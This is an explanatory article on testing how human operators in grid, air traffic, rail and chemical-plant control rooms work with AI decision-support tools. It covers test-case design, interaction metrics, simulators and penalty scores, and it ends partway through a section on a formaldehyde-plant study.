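# Testing how control-room operators work with AI decision support: metrics, test cases and expert interviews

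## What is being tested when an operator works with an AI?

In a control room, people called operators monitor and control a technical system that runs day and night, such as a power grid, a railway network, a sector of airspace or a chemical plant. Software has long shown them measurements and alarms. A decision support tool also analyses the situation and proposes actions, but the operator decides what to do. Many newer tools use artificial intelligence (AI), usually machine learning or an automated search through a very large number of possible actions.

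Testing an AI decision-support tool means finding out whether operators decide better with it than without it. This is harder than testing the software alone, because the result also depends on what the operator notices, believes and has time for.

### One decision in a grid control room

Suppose a 10 a.m. forecast shows strong wind and a power line close to its limit at 3 p.m. Current heats the line and makes the metal expand. If an overload lasts too long, protection equipment automatically disconnects the line and its current moves to neighbouring lines, which may then overload too. Engineers call it congestion when the flow would exceed what the network can safely carry. In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) also list voltage and stability limits as possible causes of congestion.

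Often no line is overloaded yet, but a failure could cause an overload. Operators check for this with contingency analysis. The software removes one line, transformer or generator from a model of the grid, recalculates the flows and records every remaining element above its limit. Then it puts the missing element back and removes the next. Engineers write N for the grid with everything in service and N-1 for the grid with one element missing. For example, two parallel lines that can each carry 100 megawatts might now carry 60 each. Every reading on the screen looks normal in the N state, but the grid is congested in the N-1 state because if one line fails, the other has to carry all 120.

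The operator has several remedies. Switching changes how lines connect to each other inside a substation, which sends current along other routes. Redispatch changes the output of power stations, and curtailment reduces generation, for instance from wind farms. Switching is the cheap option, and *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that a simple version of it could cut line congestion by 10 to 20%, a figure taken from GridOptions, a tool at the Dutch transmission company TenneT. Transmission companies still make little use of switching for this purpose because the right layout for a given situation is hard to find, though a computer can search far more layouts than a person can.

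In the example, the tool lists three plans. Plan A changes one substation and lowers the line's N-1 loading from 112% of its limit to 98%. Plan B changes three substations and reaches 85%. Plan C combines a single switching action with redispatch and reaches 80%, but redispatch costs money. The operator then roughly follows the sequence in *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023): look through the ranked list, try a candidate in a power-flow simulation, and confirm one for execution. Plan B works in the simulation, but the operator knows that a maintenance crew will be in one of the three substations until four o'clock, and the tool has no record of the crew. The operator can accept Plan A's thin margin, remove the occupied substation from Plan B and recalculate, or reject the whole list and order redispatch.

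The operator has a deadline for choosing each action, which Mussi and colleagues call the last time to decide. It is the moment the action must take effect minus the time the action needs. If an overload is expected at three o'clock and a power station needs two hours to change its output, the station must receive the order by one. Switching is much quicker, so the operator can wait for a better forecast before choosing it.

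Air traffic controllers have a similar task. Each controller is responsible for one sector of airspace and keeps the aircraft in it at least a prescribed distance apart. The controller projects the flight paths forward, spots two aircraft that will come too close, and changes the heading, altitude or speed of one while there is still room. The parallel with the grid is only partial, because contingency analysis predicts what happens if a component fails, whereas the controller mostly predicts what happens if nobody acts. Supervisors make slower decisions about when to split a busy sector between two controllers or merge two quiet ones. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) note in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that a sector's capacity depends mainly on how much traffic the controllers can monitor.

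### The algorithm, the interface, and the two working together

A test can examine three things, and a report of good results means little unless it is clear which of them the testers tested.

The first thing that can be tested is the algorithm alone, without an operator. Testers feed it recorded or simulated grid states and calculate whether its plans would work. The choice of states matters a good deal. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* points out that models trained by trial and error often learn to do nothing, because the standard layout of the grid is satisfactory most of the time. An average over ordinary hours would therefore overstate how well such a model performs.

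The interface can be tested separately from the quality of the plans behind it, by measuring what people can find, read and understand on the screen. In March, the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) presented the alarm assistant aLLarMa, which has a novice mode with more context and an expert mode with shorter explanations. Testers could find out which mode helps experts locate an alarm faster without checking whether the tool had picked out the alarm that mattered.

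The third object of testing is the operator and the AI together. Testers usually run a human-in-the-loop simulation, in which a real person makes the decisions and a simulated grid or airspace responds. They judge the pair by the final decision.

Testing an algorithm alone does not show how well an operator will perform with it, as a made-up example illustrates. An operator working alone solves 90 of 100 congestion problems, and the algorithm's first plan solves 95. Both are right on 87 problems, only the algorithm is right on 8, only the operator is right on 3, and neither is right on 2. An operator who could always pick the better answer would solve 98. An operator who accepts the algorithm's plan only when it matches their own would still solve 90. An operator who rejects the 8 good plans because they look unfamiliar and accepts the 3 bad ones because they look routine would solve 87,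 fewer than either the operator or the algorithm alone.

Delay can do the same damage, because even the best of five sound plans is useless if the operator is still comparing them when the deadline for deciding passes.

AI in one control room can also make work harder in others. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes thousands of computer simulations in which researchers gave AI to a growing number of grid operators. The whole grid's performance began to decline because operators without AI struggled to respond to the unexpected moves of those who had it. The simulations show one way things can go wrong, but they are weak evidence of how often this would happen with real crews. They suggest that testing one operator at one desk can miss effects on neighbouring operators.

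### What "quality of interaction" covers

Six dimensions recur in tests of operators and AI tools. The right-hand column applies each to the overloaded line.

| Dimension | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Task outcome | What happens to the system as a result of the decision | Whether the line stays within its limit, and at what cost |
| Workload | The mental and physical demand of the task, relative to what the person can manage | How much effort it takes to compare three plans while other alarms come in |
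| Situation awareness | Perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next | Knowing which failure would overload the line, and when |
| Trust | The operator's belief that the tool will help in an uncertain situation | Expecting the plans to be sound before checking them |
| Reliance | Acting on the tool's advice | Carrying out Plan A |
| Usability | How effectively, efficiently and comfortably people can use the interface for their task | Finding the loading figures and switching steps without a search |

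It is better for testing to separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Mussi and colleagues combine the two when they define overtrust as human reliance on an AI that exceeds its reliability. An operator may doubt a plan and still carry it out because four minutes remain, or think highly of the tool and reject its plan because of the maintenance crew. Testers can observe reliance, but they have to ask operators about trust. Overreliance is following the tool when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. To measure either, someone has to establish which advice was good, because how often the operator agrees with the tool is not enough.

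For some dimensions, neither more nor less is always better. Mussi and colleagues warn that current decision support often adds monotonous monitoring, which makes operators less engaged, so a lower workload is not necessarily an improvement. An operator can also reach a good outcome with poor situation awareness, by accepting a sound plan without understanding it, and would then not know what to do if the forecast changed. Some effects take longer to appear than any simulator session lasts. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, a design paper from the French transmission company RTE, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) feared that persuasive recommendations would gradually make operators lose their knowledge of their own grid area, and that the loss would show only when the tool failed.

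### Assistance and teaming

In assistance, the AI advises and the human decides. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call this "AI-assisted full human control" and place GridOptions in this category. In teaming, operator and AI refine a plan in dialogue. The operator might enter their own plan, see it beside the tool's plans, exclude the occupied substation and ask for a new proposal. Leyli-abadi and colleagues go further and describe joint decision-making, in which both sides can observe, decide and act, and each has to know what the other is doing. They also describe full AI control, in which the human directs autonomous functions and steps in after faults. These terms are not used consistently. Marot and colleagues already used "assistant" for a tool with two-way interaction, while *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster's 2025 design thesis carried out at TenneT, uses "assistance mode"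 for one-way advice.

The difference affects what testers can control and what they need to record. With assistance, they can fix the AI's output in advance, so every participant sees the same three plans at the same moment, including a bad one if the testers planted it. The record of each decision is short, covering the plan chosen, any changes to it and the time taken.

When the operator and the tool work as a team, testers can no longer control which plans each participant sees. What the operator types shapes what the tool proposes next, so two participants who start from the same forecast may be looking at different plans ten minutes later. Testers have to record the whole exchange and judge whether each round improved the plan or only used up time. They also have to check that the operator knew at every point who was doing what. If the tool learns from feedback, the version at the end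 of the trial will also differ from the one the first participants used. Leyli-abadi and colleagues want TenneT to try more advanced modes only after the present tool has proved reliable, robust and explainable. That order also suits testing, because a fault in a plan is much easier to trace when either the operator or the tool produced the plan alone.

### How far the tools have come by late 2026

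A few of these tools are in use, mostly for planning hours or days ahead. GridOptions, which covers the coming 24 hours, was among the first AI-based decision support tools in a transmission company's control room. In 2025 Leyli-abadi and colleagues still described such deployment as "in its infancy", and Koster found that the first tools gave advice in one direction only. The European research project AI4REALNET is building tools for closer cooperation. In *AINETUS*, an early 2026 presentation of the project's open-source software for grids, Bessa described components under test. Integration at RTE was planned for April, with releases planned through March 2027.

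The California ISO, which runs most of that state's grid, uses AI agents to review requests to take equipment out of service. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reported that operators were testing the four agents one by one in July 2025. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* (Khuhro, 2026), an account from the vendor, OATI, reports that the system was in production by the following summer. Each night it analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, and human reviewers make the final decisions. That figure measures the software's speed, not whether the reviewers now catch more problems. At PJM, a grid company in the eastern United States, the working example in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026) is a tool for checking applications to connect new power plants, which is office work rather than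 control-room work. EPRI's alarm assistant is still an early-stage demonstration, and its latest additions include "basic suggested actions".

The most prominent new tool is SMART, an AI planning tool for air traffic that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started using around three airports in the Washington region on 21 September 2026. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* describes a limited launch in which FAA staff are supposed to review every suggestion before anyone acts on it. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026), the head of the company behind the tool stresses that its users are traffic managers, who plan routes and schedules. Controllers still separate aircraft themselves.

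It is less clear what SMART should be tested for. FedScoop reports that the tool is meant to reduce delays and cancellations, not to improve safety, while the FAA's two-page summary, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, states that the tool helps controllers keep aircraft safely apart. Testers could assess the first aim by counting minutes of delay, but the second would require evidence about the controllers. Their union told WWNO (*Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, 2026) that it had taken no part in designing, testing or implementing the tool and could not yet speak to its effect on controllers.

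## How is a test case built?

Testing a tool like SMART requires a test case, which is a written description of what the tool should achieve, in which situation and by when. It starts from a scenario, the simulated course of events, and adds the AI's output, the operator's task, the measurements and the criteria for success. Testers should finish the test case before the first session, because afterwards they may be tempted to choose criteria that fit what the participants did.

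### From starting state to stopping rule

The starting state covers everything already true when the session begins: how the lines connect, how much each power station is producing, which equipment is out of service, and what the previous shift passed on. Testers can copy a recorded day or generate an artificial one. A recorded day contains real irregularities, but an operator who worked that day may remember how it ended. *AI for the Operation of Critical Infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) describes Chronix2Grid, a program that generates artificial but realistic series of electricity consumption and renewable production.

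The test case then needs an event that calls for a decision. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe decisions in power, rail and air traffic as starting from a detected event. The event can be sudden, such as a line failure, or slow, such as a forecast that worsens over an hour. Noticing a slow event is part of the task, so the testers should not announce it.

The test case also lists the information on the operator's screens and, separately, the information the AI receives. In real control rooms, the two often differ, and a test should reproduce such differences deliberately.

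Testers can play back prepared plans or let the AI tool calculate them live. Prepared output has to include whatever the tool normally shows with its plans. GridOptions, for instance, gives evidence for and against each of several options, so a test that showed only the options would not represent the tool accurately.

The operator's task needs careful wording, since "manage the congestion" leaves participants to guess whether cost matters. Dettling, Hamouche and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Black Box Problems by Assigning an Active Role to Humans*, give an example from railway dispatching. "Select the best rerouting strategy" bundles several actions and trade-offs, while identifying which trains a disruption at one place will affect during a set period is a bounded task. They wanted tasks small enough to hand to an AI, but the distinction is also useful to testers. The broader task is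 closer to the operator's real work, but scoring it takes judgement, whereas testers can check the answer to a bounded task against a list.

The time limit should come from the system itself, usually from the latest moment at which the operator can still decide. The simulation should run in real time, because if ten simulated minutes pass in one real minute, the operator has no time to telephone anyone.

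A test case usually has several acceptable outcomes. A common rule is that every plan must meet a safety condition, and the cheapest plan that meets it is best. Handing the problem to someone more senior can also be correct, and the test case should state when.

Testers then decide which data to record. They typically log what the operator opened, tried and changed, the final action, and the state of the simulated system, all timed by the same clock. Some also use questionnaires or measure body signals. AI4REALNET, for example, is developing software that estimates an operator's stress and cognitive performance from an electrocardiogram.

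Finally, the stopping rule sets when the session ends. Without it, a tester might let one struggling participant continue until the grid recovers but stop another earlier.

### A complete example

The following test case uses the overloaded line from the previous section. All the numbers are invented but meant to be realistic.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Starting state | 12:35 on a windy weekday. Line 14 can carry 400 megawatts, and no line is overloaded. A crew is working in Elm substation until 16:00, so nobody may switch anything there. |
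| Triggering event | At 12:40 a new forecast puts wind output at 900 megawatts for 15:00. If line 15 failed then, line 14 would have to carry 448 megawatts, 112% of its limit. |
| Information shown | Grid diagram, N-1 results, and the wind forecast with a high case of 1,000 megawatts. The crew appears only in the maintenance log on a second screen. The AI does not receive the log. |
| AI output | At 12:42, Plans A, B and C with their expected loadings. Plan B is at the top because it gives the lowest loading without redispatch. |
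| Operator's task | Confirm a plan that keeps line 14 within its limit at 15:00 if line 15 fails, in the high-wind case too. Among safe plans, take the cheapest. Changing a plan, making a new one and handing over to the shift supervisor are all allowed. |
| Time limit | 13:00, because redispatch needs two hours to take effect. |
| Acceptable outcomes | Any plan that passes in the table below, or a handover by 12:50, which leaves the supervisor ten minutes. |
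| Data recorded | When the operator opens the N-1 results and the log, each plan tried in the power-flow simulation, each change, the final choice and its time. |
| Stopping rule | The session ends when the operator confirms a plan or hands over, and at 13:00 at the latest. If the simulator crashes, the session does not count. |

Before the session, the testers work out what each likely decision would lead to:

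| Decision | N-1 loading, expected wind | N-1 loading, high wind | Extra cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 112% | 117% | None | Fail |
| Plan A | 98% | 103% | None | Fail |
| Plan B | 85% | 90% | None | Fail, crew in Elm |
| Plan B without Elm | 93% | 98% | None | Pass, best answer |
| Plan C | 80% | 85% | €18,000 | Pass |
| Redispatch alone | 94% | 99% | €18,000 | Pass |

The cost is based on the operator shifting 120 megawatts from one power station to another for two hours, at a net €75 per megawatt-hour. In the high-wind column, 100 extra megawatts of wind are assumed to add 20 megawatts, or five percentage points, to the load on line 14 under every plan. In a real test, the software would recalculate the flows for each plan.

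The case contains two traps. The first is Plan B, which works electrically but has a problem involving a crew that the operator can discover only on the other screen. An operator who finds the crew may then fall back on Plan A, the second trap, which needs just one substation and looks safe until the wind picks up.

The testers judge the operator's decision against both wind levels rather than the wind the simulator happens to produce. Otherwise, one who gambled on Plan A would pass whenever the wind stayed at the forecast level.

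### Choosing the set of cases

A single case covers a single afternoon. To find out where the operator and the tool run into trouble, testers can keep the same basic situation and make it harder in different ways:

- A second line also becomes overloaded, and a plan that relieves one line may burden the other.
- The forecast arrives at 12:52, leaving eight minutes instead of twenty.
- The high-wind case rises to 1,200 megawatts. That adds 15 percentage points to every loading, so Plan C becomes the only one that passes.
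- A fault elsewhere sets off 60 alarms in two minutes. Engineers call this an alarm flood.
- Measurements from one substation stop arriving.
- The AI calculates with yesterday's grid layout, so the loadings it displays are wrong.

Six difficulties, each present or absent, give 64 combinations. At 25 minutes each, one participant would need almost 27 hours. Testers can get by with far fewer if they only require that every two difficulties occur together at least once. Six cases are enough, and they take two and a half hours:

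| Case | Second overload | Late forecast | Uncertain wind | Alarm flood | Missing data | AI failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | yes | yes | – | yes | – | – |
| 3 | yes | – | yes | yes | – | yes |
| 4 | yes | – | yes | – | yes | – |
| 5 | – | yes | yes | – | yes | yes |
| 6 | – | yes | – | yes | yes | yes |

This saving makes the results harder to interpret. If operators do badly in case 5, testers cannot tell which of its four difficulties was the cause, and they have to run further cases that change one thing at a time. The AI also fails in half of these cases, presumably far more often than in operation. Participants will notice and start to distrust all its advice, so testers should mix in ordinary cases where the advice is sound. A later section covers how to score responses to wrong advice.

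Routine cases can hide poor performance on hard ones, both for an operator with a tool and for an algorithm tested alone. Suppose 95 of 100 cases are routine and 5 are hard. With one tool, operators solve 99% of the routine cases and 40% of the hard ones, or 96% overall. With another, they solve the same share of routine cases but 80% of the hard ones, or 98% overall. The second tool doubles the success rate on hard cases, where help matters most, but raises the overall figure by only two points. It is better to report results for routine and hard cases separately, and to combine them only with weights that reflect how often each kind occurs in operation.

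The test grid can also be too easy. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems*, a 2026 study of AI agents for grid planning, adjusted a standard test network so that lines and power stations reached their limits. The study's stated reason is that a grid with congestion and voltage-support problems is disproportionately harder to operate than a "copperplate" grid, in which power can flow anywhere without restriction.

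### The AI4REALNET protocol

AI4REALNET has tried to write one set of tests for power grids, railways and air traffic. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the European Commission's summary of the project's work up to September 2025, reports 62 key performance indicators (KPIs) and 12 scenarios across the three industries. According to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the test protocol covers the AI's technical performance, scalability, robustness and safety, and the best balance between AI and human. The human side includes workload, trust, usability, collaboration and long-term effects.

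Twelve scenarios give an average of only two for each of the six use cases listed on the project's software page, AI4REALNET's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*. Testers can run a scenario many times with different weather or faults, and how well the protocol covers difficult situations will depend mostly on those variations.

Mussi, Losapio and colleagues describe three open-source simulators, one for each industry. Grid2Op, from RTE, simulates a power grid on which a person or an algorithm can act. Flatland represents a railway as a two-dimensional grid of cells. Time advances in equal steps, each train makes one move per step, and trains break down at random for several steps. BlueSky, developed mainly at Delft University of Technology, simulates air traffic and can use performance data for 295 aircraft types.

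Operators work with these simulators through an interface called InteractiveAI. Bessa shows its main elements: a zoomable live view, a timeline of past events, notifications about risks, and AI suggestions that the operator can adopt. The platform is also meant to help assess workload, trust and user experience.

The project tests robustness with perturbation agents, which are programs that imitate faults and cyberattacks. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) built such agents for Grid2Op in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*. The agents corrupt the data that the AI receives but do not change the simulated grid. Robustness is how well the AI performs despite the disturbance, and resilience is how well it recovers afterwards.

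With an operator in the loop, the testers also have to choose whether to corrupt only the AI's data or the operator's screen as well. If only the AI receives the corrupted data, the operator can notice that the AI's plans do not match the screen. If the screen is also wrong, the operator may have no mismatch to notice, and a bad decision is weak evidence of poor judgement. A test case should therefore state exactly who receives the false data.

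AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* schedules two validation campaigns. Developers can correct faults between them, but if the second campaign reuses scenarios from the first, the tool may improve on those scenarios without improving in general.

Results with operators are still scarce, and so far the 62 KPIs mostly show what the project intends to measure. The Commission's summary describes how the project will assess operators but gives no figures for their performance. In 2025 the project published a study of how users experienced GridOptions, *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*. Its 2026 work on railways is at an earlier stage. Dettling and colleagues present a method and leave the evaluation of performance and human acceptance to later in the project. Schneider (2026) used five Flatland scenarios to try out a dispatching method meant for human supervision,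 but this pilot cannot replace a trial with working dispatchers.

### How realistic does the simulator have to be?

How detailed the power-flow calculation needs to be depends on the decision being tested. For an overloaded line, a fairly simple calculation may be enough. NESO, Britain's energy system operator, considers DC power flow, a fast approximation that ignores voltage differences, good enough for finding switching plans to relieve thermal congestion. The full AC calculation includes voltage differences, but NESO judges the existing switching tools too slow with it for decisions during the day. Testers still need the AC calculation if a case depends on low voltage.

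Neither version shows what happens in the seconds after a failure. *Human-Supervised Artificial Intelligence Researchers in Electric Power Systems* (2026) points out that power-flow results alone cannot show whether a grid stays stable after a disturbance. An operator could therefore pass the test with a plan that would make a real grid unstable.

One realistic Grid2Op network has 118 substations and 186 lines, whereas the French grid has around 10,000 lines. An invented network is also unfamiliar to operators. Experienced operators know the weak spots of their own grid, so testing them on an invented one takes away part of their expertise and may make the AI look more useful than it is.

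The test room can also be unrealistic. Bessa describes control rooms as fragmented, with many applications spread over several screens. If testers put everything in one window, they remove the searching and switching that take up much of a real shift. They may then find that the tool lowers workload, even though in real operation it would add another screen to watch.

Simulators most often leave out other people. In an experiment for SESAR, Europe's air traffic research programme, eight controllers, each with more than ten years' experience, spent three days separating traffic with an AI tool. Unmanned Airspace's *SESAR JU JARVIS tests AI for conflict resolution with new airspace entrants* reports that software played the pilots and handled coordination with neighbouring sectors. Automating these roles makes the sessions easier to repeat, but the software won't mishear an instruction as a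 real pilot might, or refuse to take a flight as a neighbouring controller might, unless someone programs it to.

ASTRA, another SESAR tool, forecasts complex traffic up to an hour ahead and proposes ways to resolve it. Traffic flow managers, controllers and controllers' supervisors took part in the tests. *Real-time validation of an AI-based solution* (2026) reports that the tool's solutions reduced controllers' workload. Even with all these roles involved, the participants still named coordination and the realism of the scenarios as points to improve.

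When a test uses one person in place of a team, it is hard to tell whether the team would have done better or worse. In the worked example, a colleague who had just spoken to the crew in Elm would probably object to Plan B. But two people can also each assume that the other has checked the log. A simple compromise is to have a researcher play the colleague from a script. This gives the operator someone to call, but the scripted colleague will not notice anything that is not in the script.

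Testers can also borrow scenarios from professional training, where instructors already know how hard each exercise is. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) uses a regulator-certified simulator course for trainee controllers to narrow the gap between academic simulations and real operations. Expert instructors took part in the assessment. However, the framework tests an AI acting as the controller, not a human controller who receives AI advice. A course written for people may also fail to test abilities that every trainee has but an AI may lack.

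A simulator that can replay a session is useful in any of these set-ups. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a simulated copy of British airspace in which qualified controllers can watch AI agents work, question them, step in, and replay the session. Testers could use replay to put a second controller in the exact situation the first one faced.

### When the assistant is a language model

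The worked example relies on every participant seeing the same three plans. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, may answer the same question differently each time. Often only the wording changes, but sometimes the advice does too.

Testers can save one of the model's answers and show it to every operator, which makes the results comparable but leaves the other possible answers untested. If the model answers live instead, two operators may make different decisions because they read different advice. A sensible approach is to run the case many times without an operator, sort the answers, and pick a typical one and a bad one to show to operators before any live sessions.

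Each test case has to be run many times to catch rare dangerous answers. If a model gives a dangerous answer in one run out of 20, there is about a 60% chance (0.95^10) that ten trial runs will all look fine. Testers need 59 runs without a dangerous answer to say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. This result holds only for the wording they tried. An operator in a hurry might type "what do I do about 14?" and get a different answer.

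Acceptable outcomes are also harder to define. In TNO's *How do you measure something that keeps changing?* (2026), a researcher at the Dutch institute remarks that five experts can have five opinions on what a good answer is. It helps to separate facts that anyone can check from matters of judgement. In the worked example, a correct answer has to name line 14 and the failure that would overload it, give the right loading, and, if the model has access to the log, not recommend switching in Elm. Expert graders judge whether the explanation is clear enough.

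Besides the answer, testers should also save the exact question, the model version and settings, and every document or calculation the model used. Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues (2025), in *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup*, plan something similar for a control room at the physics laboratory CERN. Each passage that their assistant retrieves from the manuals will carry a document number, version and time stamp. Testers could plant an outdated procedure and see whether the operator notices the date. They will first test the assistant on predefined scenarios in a laboratory and then in a pilot where it can read data but not control anything. The target is to answer 95% of requests within a few seconds.

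*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes connecting a language model to grid simulation software at RTE. In preliminary tests, the model carried out an N-1 analysis in several steps from a typed request. Picault and Goubet plan to test the software functions without the model, then the model's whole sequence of steps, and finally its usefulness to staff, through set tasks and group discussions. An early mistake can make the final answer wrong even if it reads well. For example, the model might load the wrong version of the grid and then analyse that version correctly.

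Their system also illustrates a problem that testers could easily miss. A full N-1 analysis produces more results than the model can process at once, so the software first filters out cases that do not exceed a limit, though the details remain available on request. Plan A's loading of 98% does not exceed a limit, so a summary of the filtered results could leave out the thin margin that the operator most needs to know about. A good test case would include such a near miss and record whether the operator asks for the details.

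*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI agents that run computer networks, ranks tests by realism. In the least realistic tests, a model answers fixed questions about logs and incidents, and a high score supports only the claim that it can write plausible operational text. In more realistic tests, the model works on a live but controlled system. According to the survey, a realistic test should also include incomplete evidence, limited access to tools, and outdated or contradictory information.

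## What do logged actions and system outcomes show?

Both simulators and real control systems log what operators do and how the system responds. The logs appeal to testers because collecting them takes little effort and does not interrupt anyone. But testers have to turn the entries into measures, and a small difference in how a measure is defined can change which operator scores better.

### From log entries to measures

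In *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025), participants ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. In one fault, the methanol tank's automatic pressure control fails, and the operator has to adjust the valve that lets nitrogen into the tank by hand. If the pressure falls too far, air gets in, the plant shuts down, and in the worst case the tank implodes.

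Suppose the fault starts 60 seconds into the session. The operator switches the valve from automatic to manual at 95 seconds and makes the last adjustment at 140 seconds, and the low-pressure alarm clears at 230 seconds. The reaction time is then 35 seconds, the response time 80 seconds and the recovery time 170 seconds. The table defines each measure for this fault and lists some of its weaknesses.

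| Measure | Calculation | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | From the start of the fault until the operator switches the valve to manual | Switching to manual repairs nothing by itself |
| Response time | From the start of the fault until the last adjustment of the valve | One late correction makes a quick operator look slow |
| Recovery time | From the start of the fault until the low-pressure alarm clears | Part of it is the time the plant needs to react |
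| Deviation from the prescribed setting | Squared difference between the operator's setting and the middle of the range in the procedure | It penalises settings that the procedure allows |
| Alarms triggered | Number of times any alarm switches on, repeats included | One value hovering around its limit can add many |
| Severity of the consequence | 1 safe, 2 traces of air in the tank, 3 air in the tank, 4 shutdown, 5 implosion | A deliberate shutdown scores worse than letting air in |

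The deviation measure penalizes correct settings that aren't in the middle of the allowed range. If the procedure allows anything from 40 to 60, a setting of 59 is correct but gets an error of (59 − 50)² = 81. Measuring how far a setting lies outside the range would avoid this. Amazu and colleagues also filled in six missing values with zero, which on this measure means a perfect setting.

They combined some of the measures into an overall grade. For the tank faults, the fastest quarter of recoveries counted as "optimal", the next quarter as "good" and the slower half as "poor". This grade ranks participants against one another, so half of them would be "poor" even if everyone had recovered the tank minutes before the deadline.

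### Why faster is not always better

In another fault at the same plant, the reactor starts to overheat because its cooling water system has failed. Only a worker out in the plant can repair the system, so the control room operator has to keep the temperature down until the 18th minute, when the repair should be finished. The "response time" for this fault is the moment of the operator's last action before the temperature rises sharply, so a longer time is better. However, the paper's discussion mentions one group's longer response times as if they were a drawback.

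Operators can also finish faster by skipping a step. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, tested ACAT, an early AI tool that recommends ways to clear N-1 violations. In one case, their participant finished in 148 seconds with the tool and 289 seconds without it. But when using the tool, the participant skipped a switching step that had been part of the successful trial run, and left larger violations behind.

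A sensible standard for speed is whether the operator meets the deadline. Anderson, Kincic and colleagues (2024), in *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies*, explain that North American operators have 15 minutes to clear violations of the limits that protect a whole region from instability or cascading failures. An operator who takes 12 minutes and checks the plan for side effects meets this deadline, as does one who takes four. Testers could score the deadline as met or missed and report the remaining time separately, since spare minutes are useful if something else goes wrong.

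Comparing the logged actions with a single model answer is just as risky, because a test case usually has several acceptable outcomes. If the voltage at a substation is too low, for example, the operator may be able to switch in a capacitor, raise the output of a nearby power station or start an idle one.

Solutions also vary because of how operators choose them. According to Anderson and colleagues, experienced operators recognise a pattern, think of one action that worked before, check it in their head or in a simulation, and consider another only if it falls short. Because they stop at the first satisfactory plan, two operators with different histories may choose different plans. *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) therefore lists several things that matter about a solution: the time it took, the violations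 that remain, what the actions cost, and whether they contribute to a later problem.

### Two penalty scores for power grids

Researchers at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) developed two scores. The system penalty measures what is still wrong with the grid, and the action penalty measures how much the operator changed. Lower is better for both, and neither depends on a model answer.

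Wenskovitch and colleagues describe the system penalty as a simple sum of how far each component lies above or below its operating limits. In symbols:

S = Σ max(0, xᵢ − uᵢ, lᵢ − xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the present value for component i, uᵢ its upper limit and lᵢ its lower limit. A component within its limits adds nothing.

The action penalty combines discrete actions, such as switching a capacitor or starting a generator, with continuous ones, such as changing a generator's output. The simplest formula that fits the description is:

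A = a · N + b · Σ |ΔGⱼ|

N is the number of discrete actions, and ΔGⱼ is the change in output of generator j, in megawatts. The bars denote absolute value, so increases and decreases both count as positive. The weights a and b reflect how costly or risky each kind of action is.

In this invented example, a discrete action counts for 10 points and each megawatt of change for 0.2 points. Voltages and line flows have different units, so the system penalty adds up how far each one is beyond its limit in percentage points. Before anyone acts, one line is 12 percentage points over its limit, another is 4 over, and one voltage is 3 below its limit, so the system penalty is 19.

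| | Discrete actions | Total change in output | Remaining violation | System penalty | Action penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 80 MW | One line at 103% | 3 | 10 + 16 = 26 |
| Ben | 3 | 240 MW | None | 0 | 30 + 48 = 78 |
| Nobody acts | 0 | 0 MW | All three | 19 | 0 |

Ben ranks first on the system penalty and Ana on the action penalty. Doing nothing gets the best possible action penalty, so it means little without the system penalty.

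If the two scores are added together, the ranking depends on how they are weighted. If each point of system penalty counts k times, Ana's total is 26 + 3k and Ben's stays at 78, so Ben comes out ahead once k exceeds about 17. Engineers and operators may well choose k differently. In their account of control-room work, Anderson and colleagues contrast engineers, who try to minimise cost, with operators, who put the reliability of the grid first whatever the cost. Reporting both scores separately is more informative because it shows the trade-off.

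A simple sum also gives ten lines that are each one point over their limits the same penalty as one line that is ten points over, though the single line is probably the more urgent problem. Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust*, present the system penalty as a set of piecewise linear functions of voltage and line flow, meaning that the penalty rises in straight lines whose slope can change at chosen points. If, for instance, each of the first five points over the limit adds 1 to the penalty and each further point adds 4, the ten small overloads still get a total penalty of 10, but the large one gets 5 + 20 = 25.

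Weber's law guided the choice of functions. It states that how noticeable a change is depends on its size relative to what is already there, so one extra alarm is easier to notice among three than among sixty. The penalties are therefore meant to reflect both the physics of a situation and how serious it looks to a person. They still depend on the grid model, and neither formula above includes the maintenance crew in the earlier test case, so switching in the substation where the crew is working would add the same ten points as any other switching action.

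### Adding support step by step at a formaldehyde plant

Amazu and colleagues recruited 92 volunteers and divided them into four groups of 23. Most were master's students in chemical engineering, joined by some staff who knew the process, and their average age was 25. Each group had everything the previous one had, plus one more kind of support:
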